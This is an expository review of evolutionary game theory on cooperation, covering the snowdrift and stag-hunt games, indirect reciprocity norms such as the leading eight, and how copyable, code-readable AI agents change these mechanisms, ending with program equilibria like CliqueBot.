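An individual can also invest in another whose self-interested behaviour then benefits the investor, which Richard Connor named pseudo-reciprocity. A bird that feeds another's chicks, for instance, may later be safer because it lives in a larger group. *The benefits of mutualism* (Connor 1995) lists pseudo-reciprocity alongside reciprocity and help for relatives as a source of "invested" benefits. Controlling cheats is not the main problem in pseudo-reciprocity, because the partner provides the benefit by doing what suits it anyway, whereas in reciprocity the partner must give something up to return help and may be tempted not to.

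Suppose investing lowers an individual's payoff by 1, and a partner who receives the investment then raises the investor's payoff by 2 without lowering its own. The investor gains 1 overall without any partner assortment, even if nobody else in the population invests. Pseudo-reciprocity can therefore start from a single individual, which tit-for-tat cannot do in a well-mixed population.

However, investors receive 2 more from others than non-investors do. If that benefit went to a random individual instead, investors would lose 1 by investing. By the test applied earlier to tit-for-tat, pseudo-reciprocity therefore depends on assortment in what individuals receive. But it fits the help version of the reduction claim only if "help" includes benefits that the giver loses nothing by providing. It does not fit if the benefit goes equally to everyone in the group, as greater safety might. A helper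 then receives no more from others than a non-helper in the same group, and it gains by investing only if its own share of the benefit is larger than what it gives up.

Pseudo-reciprocity is hard to rule out in the field because a helper could benefit in many ways. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, a study of superb starlings, lists future breeding positions, mates and resources among the possible benefits. It adds that by-product benefits do not exclude reciprocity, since one act of help can bring both. *Reciprocity versus pseudo-reciprocity* likewise calls the two a false dichotomy.

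### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing the road takes a total effort of c and lets both drivers get home, which is worth b to each. If both shovel, they split the effort. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work but still gets home. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
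|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c/2 = 2.5 | b − c = 2 |
| Player defects | b = 3 | 0 |

The best choice is to do the opposite of one's partner. If x is the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, the average payoffs are

cooperator: x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2

defector: xb

They are equal when b − c = x(b − c/2), which gives

x = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c)

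With b = 3 and c = 1, the stable share of cooperators is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Cooperators earn more than defectors below this share and less above it. At 80%, everyone averages 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 they would earn if all cooperated, so there is still a social dilemma. If the cost is more than the benefit but less than twice the benefit, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Taylor and Day (2004) call this version the blizzard game in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*

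When pairs form at random, four in five partners cooperate, whether the player is a cooperator or a defector. Cooperation therefore persists with no assortment of either kind. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) recognise this exception in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, but they also write that essentially all mechanisms that promote cooperation do so by producing positive assortment. Doebeli and Fletcher later wrote the main defence of the assortment account.

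Larger groups can behave the same way if each further contribution is worth less than the one before. In the earlier public goods game with groups of four, b = 6 and c = 1, cooperation spread to everyone when groups formed at random. If each contribution is instead worth half as much as the previous one, the first contributor in a group gains a net 0.5 from contributing, but a second loses 0.25. Doebeli and Hauert's formula gives a stable share of about 25% cooperators.

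Such games may be common in nature. Doebeli and Hauert give the example of yeast cells that release an enzyme to digest food around them. Other cells can use the digested food without making the enzyme, but a cell surrounded by non-producers may still do better by making it than by starving.

### Why living among neighbours can reduce cooperation

Spatial structure helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma by letting them cluster, but in 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that it often hinders them in the snowdrift game. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, measured this effect on a square grid where individuals play with their eight nearest neighbours and sometimes copy one that earns more. Compared with a well-mixed population, the grid raised cooperation only when the benefit was more than about 5.5 times the cost. At lower ratios,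 including 3 to 1, it reduced cooperation, often by more than ten percentage points.

Cooperators disappeared when b/c fell below 8/7. At that ratio, a lone cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 8(b − c), which equals the b that each neighbouring defector gets from exploiting it. In a well-mixed population at the same ratio, 22% would still cooperate.

The shape of the clusters helps explain the loss. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator that spreads into an area of defectors earns 2 from each of them, while the defectors earn nothing from one another. A defector that spreads into an area of cooperators earns 3 from each, while the cooperators earn 2.5 from one another. Each type does well when surrounded by the other, so cooperators form thin branches instead of the compact blocks seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. EvoLudo shows a solid band of cooperators growing branches into the defectors'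 area, then thinning to a skeleton as defectors move in between the branches. Doebeli and Hauert explain that this long, ragged boundary gives defectors more cooperators to exploit.

Local competition also matters, as it does under birth–death updating, because a cooperator and the defector it competes with are each other's neighbours. If all their other neighbours are placed at random and a share q of them cooperate, the cooperator earns 16 + 3.5q and the defector earns 3 + 21q. These payoffs are equal at q = 0.74, so competing with neighbours would lower the stable share of cooperators from 80% to 74% even without clusters.

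Fu and colleagues attribute the low level of cooperation to "negative assortment". Under their unusual definition, assortment is negative when fewer than half of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, whatever the share of cooperators in the population. If 30% of a population cooperated and everyone were placed at random, their measure would be negative although there was no assortment. A negative value therefore does not show that cooperators meet one another less often than chance would predict.

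Without local competition, partner assortment increases cooperation in the snowdrift game. A matching probability r of 0.1 raises the stable share of cooperators from 80% to 91%, and any r above 1/6 leads to full cooperation. The grid changes who competes with whom as well as who meets whom, so it does not produce this result.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

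| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Player hunts hare | 1 | 1 |

If everyone hunts stag, switching to hare lowers a hunter's payoff from 4 to 1, so cooperation is stable under random pairing. If everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter gets 0 while the others get 1. With random pairing, stag hunters average 4x, where x is their share of the population, and hare hunters average 1, so stag hunting spreads only once x exceeds a quarter.

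With partner assortment r, stag hunters spread if

4[r + (1 − r)x] > 1

The critical share falls from 25% to 17% at r = 0.1 and to about 6% at r = 0.2. Above r = 1/4, stag hunting can spread from a single hunter. In general, a rare cooperator succeeds when r exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), the loss from cooperating alone divided by the gain from having a partner who cooperates too. Fletcher and Zwick's ten-round game is also a stag hunt when all ten rounds are counted as one interaction, and there r only needs to exceed 1/31.

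A population can therefore need assortment to start cooperating but not to continue. If r falls to zero once stag hunters make up more than a quarter of the population, they keep spreading. In the donation game with unconditional helpers, by contrast, cooperation would decline as soon as assortment ended.

Under random pairing, stag hunters and hare hunters meet equally many stag hunters, but a stag-hunting partner raises a stag hunter's payoff by 4 and a hare hunter's by nothing. This benefit exists only when both partners hunt stag, so nobody could redirect it to a hare hunter, although one could describe it as stag hunters receiving more help. The benefit comes from acting together, which is a different cause from assortment.

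Such a bonus can also change which game individuals are playing, as Van Cleve and Akçay point out. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a bonus of more than 1 for mutual cooperation turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. (Contracts can do something similar for artificial agents by attaching payments to their choices.)

### Mutualism between species

When one species helps another, the helper's gene cannot benefit copies of itself in the recipient. Mutualism is therefore a counterexample to any claim that cooperation requires genetic similarity between helper and recipient. Partly for this reason, biologists have traditionally treated it separately from altruism within a species.

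Fletcher and Doebeli argue that the same condition still applies to both. Helpers compete with non-helpers of their own species, so whether helping spreads depends on which of them receives more help from the other species.

Fletcher and Doebeli cite a 1998 model by Doebeli and Nancy Knowlton in which spatial structure produces this assortment. As Doebeli and Hauert describe it, members of two species repeatedly invest in one another but compete to reproduce only within their own species. Mutualism can evolve if both populations are spatially structured. István Scheuring later showed analytically that it does not evolve in this setting when the populations are unstructured. Limited movement can favour mutualists because both species leave more offspring where they help each other, and those offspring settle near one another.

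In Fletcher and Zwick's simulations, pairs form at random across species, so cooperation depends on conditional behaviour. One simulation uses the earlier case, in which a helper in the first species gives up 2 to provide 1.5 and a helper in the second gives up 0.1 to provide 5. Each pair meets for four rounds. Both species contain tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, with tit-for-tat players starting at 20% of the first species and 10% of the second.

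A tit-for-tat player exchanges help in all four rounds with another tit-for-tat player, but helps a defector only once. If Q is the share of tit-for-tat players in the second species, those in the first receive 3Q more helpful acts than defectors of their own species and give 1 + 3Q more. They spread when

5 × 3Q > 2(1 + 3Q)

or Q > 2/9. The second species' tit-for-tat players pay so little that they need only about 2.4% of the first species to be reciprocators. At the start, tit-for-tat therefore declines in the first species and grows in the second. Once it passes 22% in the second species, it begins to recover in the first, and both eventually cooperate fully.

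As with tit-for-tat within a species, only the help version of the claim covers this case. Even that version does not cover every mutualism, because when two species join a flock for their own safety, neither needs extra help from the other to make up for a cost.

### Whether strong altruism is a fair limit

Defenders of the assortment account can reply that it requires assortment only for strong altruism, where helpers suffer a net loss from their own act. Self-interested sentinels and the first few shovellers in a snowdrift game are not strong altruists in this sense. Help between species can be strongly altruistic, so the reply does not cover it, but defenders can point out that this help is still assorted, in that helpers receive more of it than non-helpers do.

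The snowdrift game provides a good test of this limit because the effect of cooperating on the actor changes with the share of cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating raises a player's payoff by 2 if its partner defects and lowers it by 0.5 if its partner cooperates. With random pairing, the average effect is

2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 2 − 2.5x

which is positive below x = 0.8 and negative above it. Cooperation therefore stops spreading at the point where the act begins to cost the actor more than it returns. The narrower claim correctly predicts that something else must sustain cooperation above 80%, and partner assortment can do so.

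This is partly arithmetic, since under random pairing only an individual's own act can give it an advantage. But the limit does not make the claim true by definition, provided researchers measure the act's effect before they know whether it spreads. For example, they could make a yeast cell stop producing its enzyme and compare its growth among neighbours that produce the enzyme and among neighbours that do not. The lone babblers are a natural but imperfect version of this experiment, because moving to a foreign territory changed other things besides their company.

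The limit would become circular if defenders called an act altruistic only when it turned out to need assortment, or if they counted a stag hunter's bonus as extra help whenever the number of helpful acts failed to explain the result. In pseudo-reciprocity, the investment is not strong altruism if we count the eventual return as an effect of the investor's own act, but it is costly help that depends on assortment if we count the return as a benefit from the partner. Either description can be correct, but defenders who choose between them after seeing the outcome also make the claim impossible to refute.

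Restricting the claim to strong altruism is also reasonable, because help that harms the helper was the original puzzle. But defenders then have to give up the broader claim that all cooperation depends on assortment, and the narrower claim may leave out much of the cooperation in nature. Fu and colleagues discuss predator inspection by sticklebacks and enzyme production by yeast, and conclude that the data either cannot distinguish a Prisoner's Dilemma from a snowdrift game or seem to favour the snowdrift game.

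## Reputation and the cost of observing others

Nowak's rule for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, assumes that discriminators keep a good reputation when they refuse to help a defector. More detailed models specify how reputations form. In most of them, two random individuals meet as donor and recipient, and only the donor can help. An observer then labels the donor good or bad, and later donors use the label to decide whether to help that individual.

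An action rule determines whom a donor helps, and a social norm determines the label the donor gets for helping or refusing. Whether discriminators do well depends on the norm, especially on the label a donor gets for refusing with good reason.

### Judging a refusal

Suppose that Ann refuses to help Bob, a known defector. Three well-known norms give her different labels.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
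|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Suppose Ann can help Bob, who has a bad reputation. Under image scoring, observers consider only whether she helped, so she gets a bad reputation if she refuses. Under simple standing, her reputation is good whether she helps him or not. Under stern judging, it is good only if she refuses.

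Image scoring therefore penalises donors who refuse to help a defector. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann saves 1 by refusing Bob but loses the 3 that the next donor would have given her. Mistakes make this problem worse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* notes that image scoring does not stabilise cooperation once people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

A short calculation shows why. Let g be the share of a population of discriminators in good standing, e the probability that intended help fails, and suppose that only a donor's latest act counts. Under image scoring, donors end up good only if they meet a good recipient and their help succeeds, so g = (1 − e)g. This is possible only if g = 0. One failure makes a donor bad, whoever refuses that donor becomes bad too, and the damage spreads. Under simple standing and stern judging, donors who refuse bad recipients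 are also good:

g = (1 − e)g + (1 − g)

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) derives from this that, when everyone discriminates, the share of the population in good standing is g = 1/(1 + e), where e is the probability that intended help fails. If 5% of intended help fails, about 95% of the population is in good standing.

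### The leading eight

In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of 16 action rules and 256 norms, where a norm could assign a donor's label based on the donor's action and both parties' previous labels. Only eight combinations, which do not include image scoring, sustained high cooperation in the donation game and resisted every rare alternative action rule. These are now known as the leading eight.

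Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the leading eight strategies have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Donors who refuse to help good recipients become bad. Good donors can refuse to help bad recipients and stay good, and bad donors can become good again by helping good recipients. The strategies' action rules differ only when both parties are bad, in which case the donor helps under L1 and L2 but refuses under the other six. Their norms differ only in how observers judge three other acts.

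| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad |

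Glynatsi and colleagues also derive a formula for the long-term value of a good reputation. When errors are rare, this value is b under all eight norms, because a good reputation lasts until its holder next acts as a donor, and the holder is a recipient once, on average, before then. Helping a recipient in good standing therefore benefits the donor whenever b exceeds c.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two ways in which information can be incomplete. If observers see only one act in five, each label lasts five times as long, so a good label is worth 5b. The donor has a one-in-five chance of being seen, so helping still brings b on average. But if donors know a recipient's label only one time in five, and help whenever they don't know it, a good label is worth only b/5. This second kind of ignorance is what q measures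 in Nowak's rule, and it is a much more serious obstacle than the first.

### Random partners, unequal help

Individuals meet at random in all these models, so only the help version of the reduction claim can hold. That version implies that a norm must keep discriminators in good standing more often than defectors.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, also say that reputation's basic function is to sort the population so that reciprocators can direct help to others with the same strategy. They examined 1,048,576 combinations of action rules and norms, including norms that take the partner's action into account. They call a norm "consistent" if, whenever the partner follows the prevailing action rule, observers label as good exactly those who follow it too. They prove that, if intended help never fails, a norm is consistent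 if and only if followers of the rule are labelled good more often than any rare deviant.

Only L2 and L6 among the leading eight are consistent, yet all eight are stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma. L1 shows how an inconsistent norm can be stable. Under L1, unconditional helpers have as good a reputation as discriminators and receive as much help, but discriminators do slightly better because they save c whenever they refuse to help a bad recipient. Assortment explains why L1 keeps out defectors, but discriminators do better than unconditional helpers because they help less often.

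Consistency matters more in other games. Peña and colleagues show that, when errors are rare, the only highly cooperative systems stable in all the Prisoner's Dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts they consider are consistent and "contrite". Contrite individuals help everyone while their own standing is bad. L2 is the only one of the leading eight to qualify.

### Paying to look

In Taylor and Nowak's model of reputation, looking up a partner's record is free. Suppose instead that a discriminator pays s in every encounter to look for the record, which it finds with probability q. Among other discriminators, it earns b − c − s. A rare defector among them still earns b(1 − q). Discriminators resist defectors if

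b − c − s > b(1 − q)

which simplifies to

q > (c + s)/b

With b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.5. (If s applies only to successful searches, the threshold is c/(b − s), or 0.4.) Discriminators also have a harder time getting started. At q = 0.8, they do better than defectors only when they make up more than 44% of the population, compared with 12.5% when s = 0.

Unconditional helpers are a greater threat because no value of q keeps them out. They help everyone, so they have a good reputation without checking anyone else's. The table shows payoffs as they replace discriminators, with q = 0.8 and defectors still rare.

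| Discriminators | Unconditional helpers | Discriminator's payoff | Helper's payoff | Rare defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.5 | 2 | 2.28 |

Helpers earn s more than discriminators in every row. Defectors start to increase once discriminators fall below about 53% of the population, and they earn more than anyone else once discriminators fall below 42%. Discriminators can earn more than helpers only when defectors exceed s/(cq), or 62.5% of the population, because only then do discriminators save more by refusing to help than they lose by observing others. By that point there are too few discriminators to beat the defectors.

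A smaller cost does not solve the problem. With s = 0.1, the three types earn the same when about 46% are helpers, 42% discriminators and 12.5% defectors. But this balance is unstable, and after a small disturbance the population eventually becomes all defectors.

In repeated games, unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players only by chance, but selection favours them when observing others is costly. Observing is in effect another form of altruism, since it protects the whole population from defectors and observers receive no more help than non-observers.

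Stern judging can make it worthwhile to check a recipient's reputation, because unconditional helpers lose their good standing when they help someone in bad standing. If records are complete and 5% of intended help fails, about 95% of discriminators are in good standing, compared with 91% of rare unconditional helpers. Discriminators receive more help and avoid the cost of helping bad recipients, so they stay ahead if checking costs less than about 0.17. If only 1% of intended help fails, checking has to cost less than about 0.04, because there are fewer bad recipients, and only with them do discriminators and unconditional helpers act differently.

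### Paying to report

Reputation systems also need someone to record and spread what donors did. *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer* (Suzuki and Kimura, 2013) models this reporting as costly to the observer. Reporting has no effect on the observer's own reputation, so an individual does best by never reporting, whatever the norm and however large the benefit of cooperation. In its simulations, a reporting cost of 1% of that benefit was enough to stop cooperation from evolving under image scoring, standing and stern judging.

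Suzuki and Kimura's result for reporting is less favorable to cooperation than the one for looking, because someone who looks can avoid helping bad recipients, while a report is useful only to others. They also tried giving observers a bad reputation for not reporting, but this required someone to watch the observers, and cooperation evolved only if this extra watching was free.

In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, participants shared information less often when sharing cost more, and also when they had to compete with one another.

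One remedy is to let an institution do the observing. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, propose organised monitors who live on fees. Sasaki and colleagues add a way to make people pay such fees. Everyone has the chance to pay k in advance, and discriminators refuse to help anyone who did not. Under simple standing or stern judging, a population of paying discriminators is then stable if

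k < (b − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e)

With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% of help failing, k can be as high as 1.8. The scheme works by creating assortment where there was none, since people who pay for the records receive more help than people who don't. But while everyone pays, individuals who would help non-payers do as well as those who would refuse, so they can spread by chance and weaken the penalty for not paying.

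### When observers disagree

The models behind the leading eight also assume that everyone agrees on each individual's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that a central authority in effect assigns each reputation and the whole population adopts it. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) instead let each individual form its own opinions.

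*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) gives the full results. Individuals saw 90% of encounters and misread 5% of those they saw. The first three columns of figures come from populations with equal numbers of discriminators (followers of the norm in question), unconditional helpers and defectors. The last column comes from simulations in which these types competed, with b = 5 and c = 1.

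| Norm | Discriminators they consider good | Helpers they consider good | Defectors they consider good | Discriminators' average share under selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
| L7 | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| L8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

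Stern judging (L6) does so badly because two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under simple standing, they disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses. Labels under stern judging eventually become random, so discriminators help defectors as often as they help each other. This is good evidence for the help version of the reduction claim. Partners still meet at random and help is still worth b, but once discriminators no longer receive more help than defectors do, defectors take over.

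L8 survives half the time only because its followers consider everyone bad and behave like defectors. Under L1 and L7, the population cycles as unconditional helpers replace discriminators, defectors replace the helpers, and discriminators eventually return. L2 is the most successful, but cooperation under it rarely exceeds 65–70%, because its followers often disagree about one another. Peña and colleagues' consistency condition, which assumes public labels, does not predict these results, since L2 and L6 both satisfy it.

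*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) shows that, under any norm, discriminators can't keep out both defectors and unconditional helpers if opinions are completely independent. In that case, a donor's opinion of a recipient doesn't predict how observers will judge the donor. The donor should therefore help everyone if helping improves the donor's reputation enough to offset c, and no one otherwise.

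Public information provides that correlation. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) finds that public information gives discriminators a large advantage once there are enough of them. Discriminators resist defectors if helping a good recipient, rather than refusing, raises the chance of a good reputation by more than the cost-to-benefit ratio of helping, c/b. This increase plays the same role as q.

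Gossip can also make opinions converge. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* cites an earlier model in which enough rounds of communication made gossip robust against mistakes, but it treats deliberate lies as a separate threat. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) likewise separates deciding how to act from deciding what to tell others.

Forgiveness is less reliable than in repeated games. Schmid found that when followers of the leading eight sometimes forgave a bad act in private, cooperation fell further, because each act of forgiveness created a new disagreement. Keeping a running score for each person and considering that person good above a threshold worked better, because one mistaken observation mattered less. With this scoring, four of the leading eight evolved and sustained high cooperation despite considerable noise.

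Under an even simpler rule, Generous Scoring, observers consider anyone who helped last time good and forgive a refusal with some probability. They ignore the recipient's standing, so disagreements about recipients cannot lead to disagreements about donors. If everyone sees every act and the probability of forgiveness is f, helping costs c and brings an extra b(1 − f) later. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping gives a higher payoff than refusing as long as observers forgive less than two thirds of refusals. At exactly two thirds, the payoffs are equal, so no other action rule can do better.

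### Groups of three or more

In a group, a donor often cannot refuse one person without refusing everyone. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a public goods game in which three randomly chosen players can each contribute 1 to a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. They identify 128 especially robust combinations of norm and action rule. All of them follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", under which good players contribute if both partners are good and withhold if exactly one is bad.

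If the pot doubles in value, three players in good standing each gain 1. A lone defector in bad standing gets nothing, because neither partner contributes. Groups form at random, so the assortment is again only in who receives help.

But withholding also hurts the good partner. If 5% of people are in bad standing, a good player has exactly one bad partner in 9.5% of groups of three. In groups of ten, this would rise to 30%, so withholding would disrupt cooperation much more often.

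In pairs, the share of good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts, but in groups, 12 of the 128 combinations have a second stable state in which almost everyone is bad. In these cases, bad players either cannot regain a good reputation or can do so only alongside good players, who have become too rare. Wei and colleagues find that this second state exists only if observers mislabel people as bad much more often than as good.

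### What better records would change

Some of these difficulties come from limited attention, memory and communication. If everyone could check the same complete records without effort, q would be 1 and s would be 0. Discriminators would then resist defectors whenever b exceeded c, and unconditional helpers would no longer gain by not checking records. Agents that can read a partner's code may avoid some of these limits.

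Two observers with identical records can still disagree if they apply different norms, and even a norm that everyone shares can be misleading. For example, in a population of defectors with perfect public records, simple standing and stern judging make a defector good when it refuses a bad recipient and bad when it refuses a good one, so half of the defectors are in good standing at any time. A lone discriminator would help that half and lose c/2 per encounter. Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, a bad individual can't become good by refusing, so all the defectors end up bad. The discriminator then loses nothing, but it also gains nothing until it meets another discriminator.

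Even when records are free, discriminators and unconditional helpers get the same payoff if nobody is in bad standing, so helpers can still replace discriminators by chance. If reporting lowers the reporter's payoff even slightly, individuals with perfect memories still do better by leaving it to others.

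## Copyable and transparent agents: which mechanisms survive

Software agents differ from organisms in two ways that affect cooperation. Anyone who has an agent's files can copy it exactly, which changes how strategies spread. Another agent may also be able to read its code before dealing with it, and this can replace memory and reputation, even when the two meet only once.

### Copying in place of births

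Selection requires only that some strategies leave more copies than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats each running instance of an AI system as an individual with a fixed amount of computing power. An instance's offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle, and it can have more of them if it attracts revenue and attention.

Replacing births with copying does not by itself help cooperators. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), each new model is a copy of a parent, sometimes with mutations. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its fitness and β is the selection strength. If F were the payoff from the donation game in a large well-mixed population, the ratio of cooperators to defectors would be multiplied by e^(−βc) in each generation, where c is the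 cost of cooperating. With β = 1 and c = 1, cooperators would fall from 50% to 27% of the population in one generation, however large the benefit.

Whether people copy single agents or whole teams matters more. Suppose a company runs several teams of ten agents, and the agents play the donation game within their team, with b = 3 and c = 1. In a team of eight cooperators and two defectors, each defector earns 2.67 and each cooperator 1.33. The team earns 16 in total, compared with 4 for a team of two cooperators and eight defectors. Copying the best-earning agents will therefore spread defection, while copying the best-earning teams will spread cooperation. Copying whole teams amounts to group selection without the contest within each group that cooperators tend to lose.

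Software also makes it easier to introduce a new strategy. André and Nolfi's selfish robots were at least 15 mutations away from a working reciprocator, but a programmer can write tit-for-tat in a few lines and release enough copies to pass the critical share. Useful habits don't have to arise by mutation either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares AI systems that inherit what earlier ones learned to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

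### What replaces each biological requirement

| Requirement in organisms | Mechanisms that rely on it | Substitute in software | When the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births that pass on the strategy | All five | People copy programs that perform well | Every instance already runs the same program |
| Offspring that stay near their parents | Kin selection without recognition, network reciprocity, group selection | Users copy from neighbours, or owners run copies together | Everyone copies the best program available anywhere |
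| Recognition of relatives or partners | Kin selection with recognition, direct reciprocity | Agents compare code or check identities | Agents disclose false code or change identity |
| Memory of past encounters | Direct reciprocity | Stored logs | Operators delete instances or split them into several |
| Affordable observation | Indirect reciprocity | Public logs or readable code | Nobody pays for reporting or checking |

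Network reciprocity is the most fragile of the five mechanisms. It works when firms copy strategies from their neighbors in the network, such as when a firm replaces its agent with one that a trading partner uses. If firms instead copy from a worldwide ranking, cooperators no longer form clusters, and the network protects them no more than random meetings would.

Direct reciprocity requires the same partners to meet again. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may have no unique future self, because its operator can copy or branch it. Reciprocity may then be harder to establish if agents don't care about the reputation of their later versions. This problem affects agents that decide by looking ahead. Selection can still favor reciprocity, because an operator that judges a program by the total earnings of all its instances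 will keep a successful reciprocator regardless of what any one instance cares about.

### Identical copies and the lack of variation

Two copies of a program that uses no random numbers will act alike if they receive the same input. If copies meet only one another, assortment is complete and relatedness r is 1, so an unconditionally cooperative program spreads whenever b exceeds c.

Copies of a program meet more often than chance only if something brings them together, such as an owner that runs them on the same task or a platform that matches them. If two programs each make up half of a large population and pairs form at random, each instance meets a copy of itself half the time. That equals the program's share of the population, so assortment (r) is 0.

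If the whole population runs one program, every partner is a copy, but r is undefined. Hamilton's measure divides a covariance by the variance of the trait, and both are 0 when the trait does not vary. Cohen and colleagues' restatement of Fletcher and Doebeli's condition, c < b(pC − pD), has the same problem. Here pC and pD are the chances that a cooperator and a defector receive help, and pD is undefined when there are no defectors. Selection cannot act on such a population either, because it contains no alternative program.

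A uniform population can be unstable. If every instance cooperates unconditionally and one switches to defection, selection resumes and favours the defector.

Identical agents may still have a reason to cooperate, but it lies in how they decide. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Suppose two agents are cooperating and one considers defecting. It expects its partner to switch too with probability m, the similarity between them. Cooperating gives b − c and defecting gives b(1 − m), so cooperation is an equilibrium if

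m ≥ c/b

The inequality resembles Hamilton's rule, but m describes one agent's expectation about another, while r compares carriers of a strategy with non-carriers. Among exact copies m is 1, even where r is undefined. Evidential decision theory accepts the reasoning behind the inequality, but causal decision theory rejects it because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Exact copies are rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues note that to be exact copies, two language-model agents would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

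### Shared policy and shared interests

Copies that serve different owners usually have different instructions, and their interests can be directly opposed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a customer's agent negotiating a price with a seller's agent when one company developed and runs both. A price concession gives one side only what the other loses, so even complete assortment cannot make it profitable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) makes a similar point about functionally identical clones that each want the same scarce resource for themselves.

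In a donation game, by contrast, two separate owners would each earn 2 instead of 0 if their copies cooperated. But even though the copies start from the same program, each owner is still tempted to secretly change its own copy to defect, which could earn it 3.

The temptation disappears when one owner collects all the payoffs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers a single principal that deploys several agents on a joint task. Each act of help then adds b − c to the owner's total, whichever agent receives it, so the owner does best if all its agents cooperate. This holds even if the agents are not copies, and whatever the value of r. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers an extreme case in which all instances of a lineage act together. The lineage is then in effect the individual, and one instance's apparent sacrifice is a transfer within it.

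Perrault and Wilder describe how the two sources of cooperation would lead to different behavior when an agent meets a copy whose reward is opposed to its own. An agent that values its group for the group's own sake should keep cooperating, while one that cooperates because copies share its goals should stop.

### Programs that cooperate only with identical code

When agents can read each other's code, their owners can protect themselves without having shared interests. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a set of such programs in which no player can gain by replacing its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that this allows credible commitments, because a program's code shows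 how it would respond to every possible opponent.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its partner's code equals its own and otherwise defects. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described one in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. The program needs its own code for the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that either the rules can supply this code or programmers can use a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. The rules must also deal with programs that never finish, for example by counting them as defectors.

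CliqueBot's payoffs follow directly.

| | Partner is CliqueBot | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | b − c = 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |

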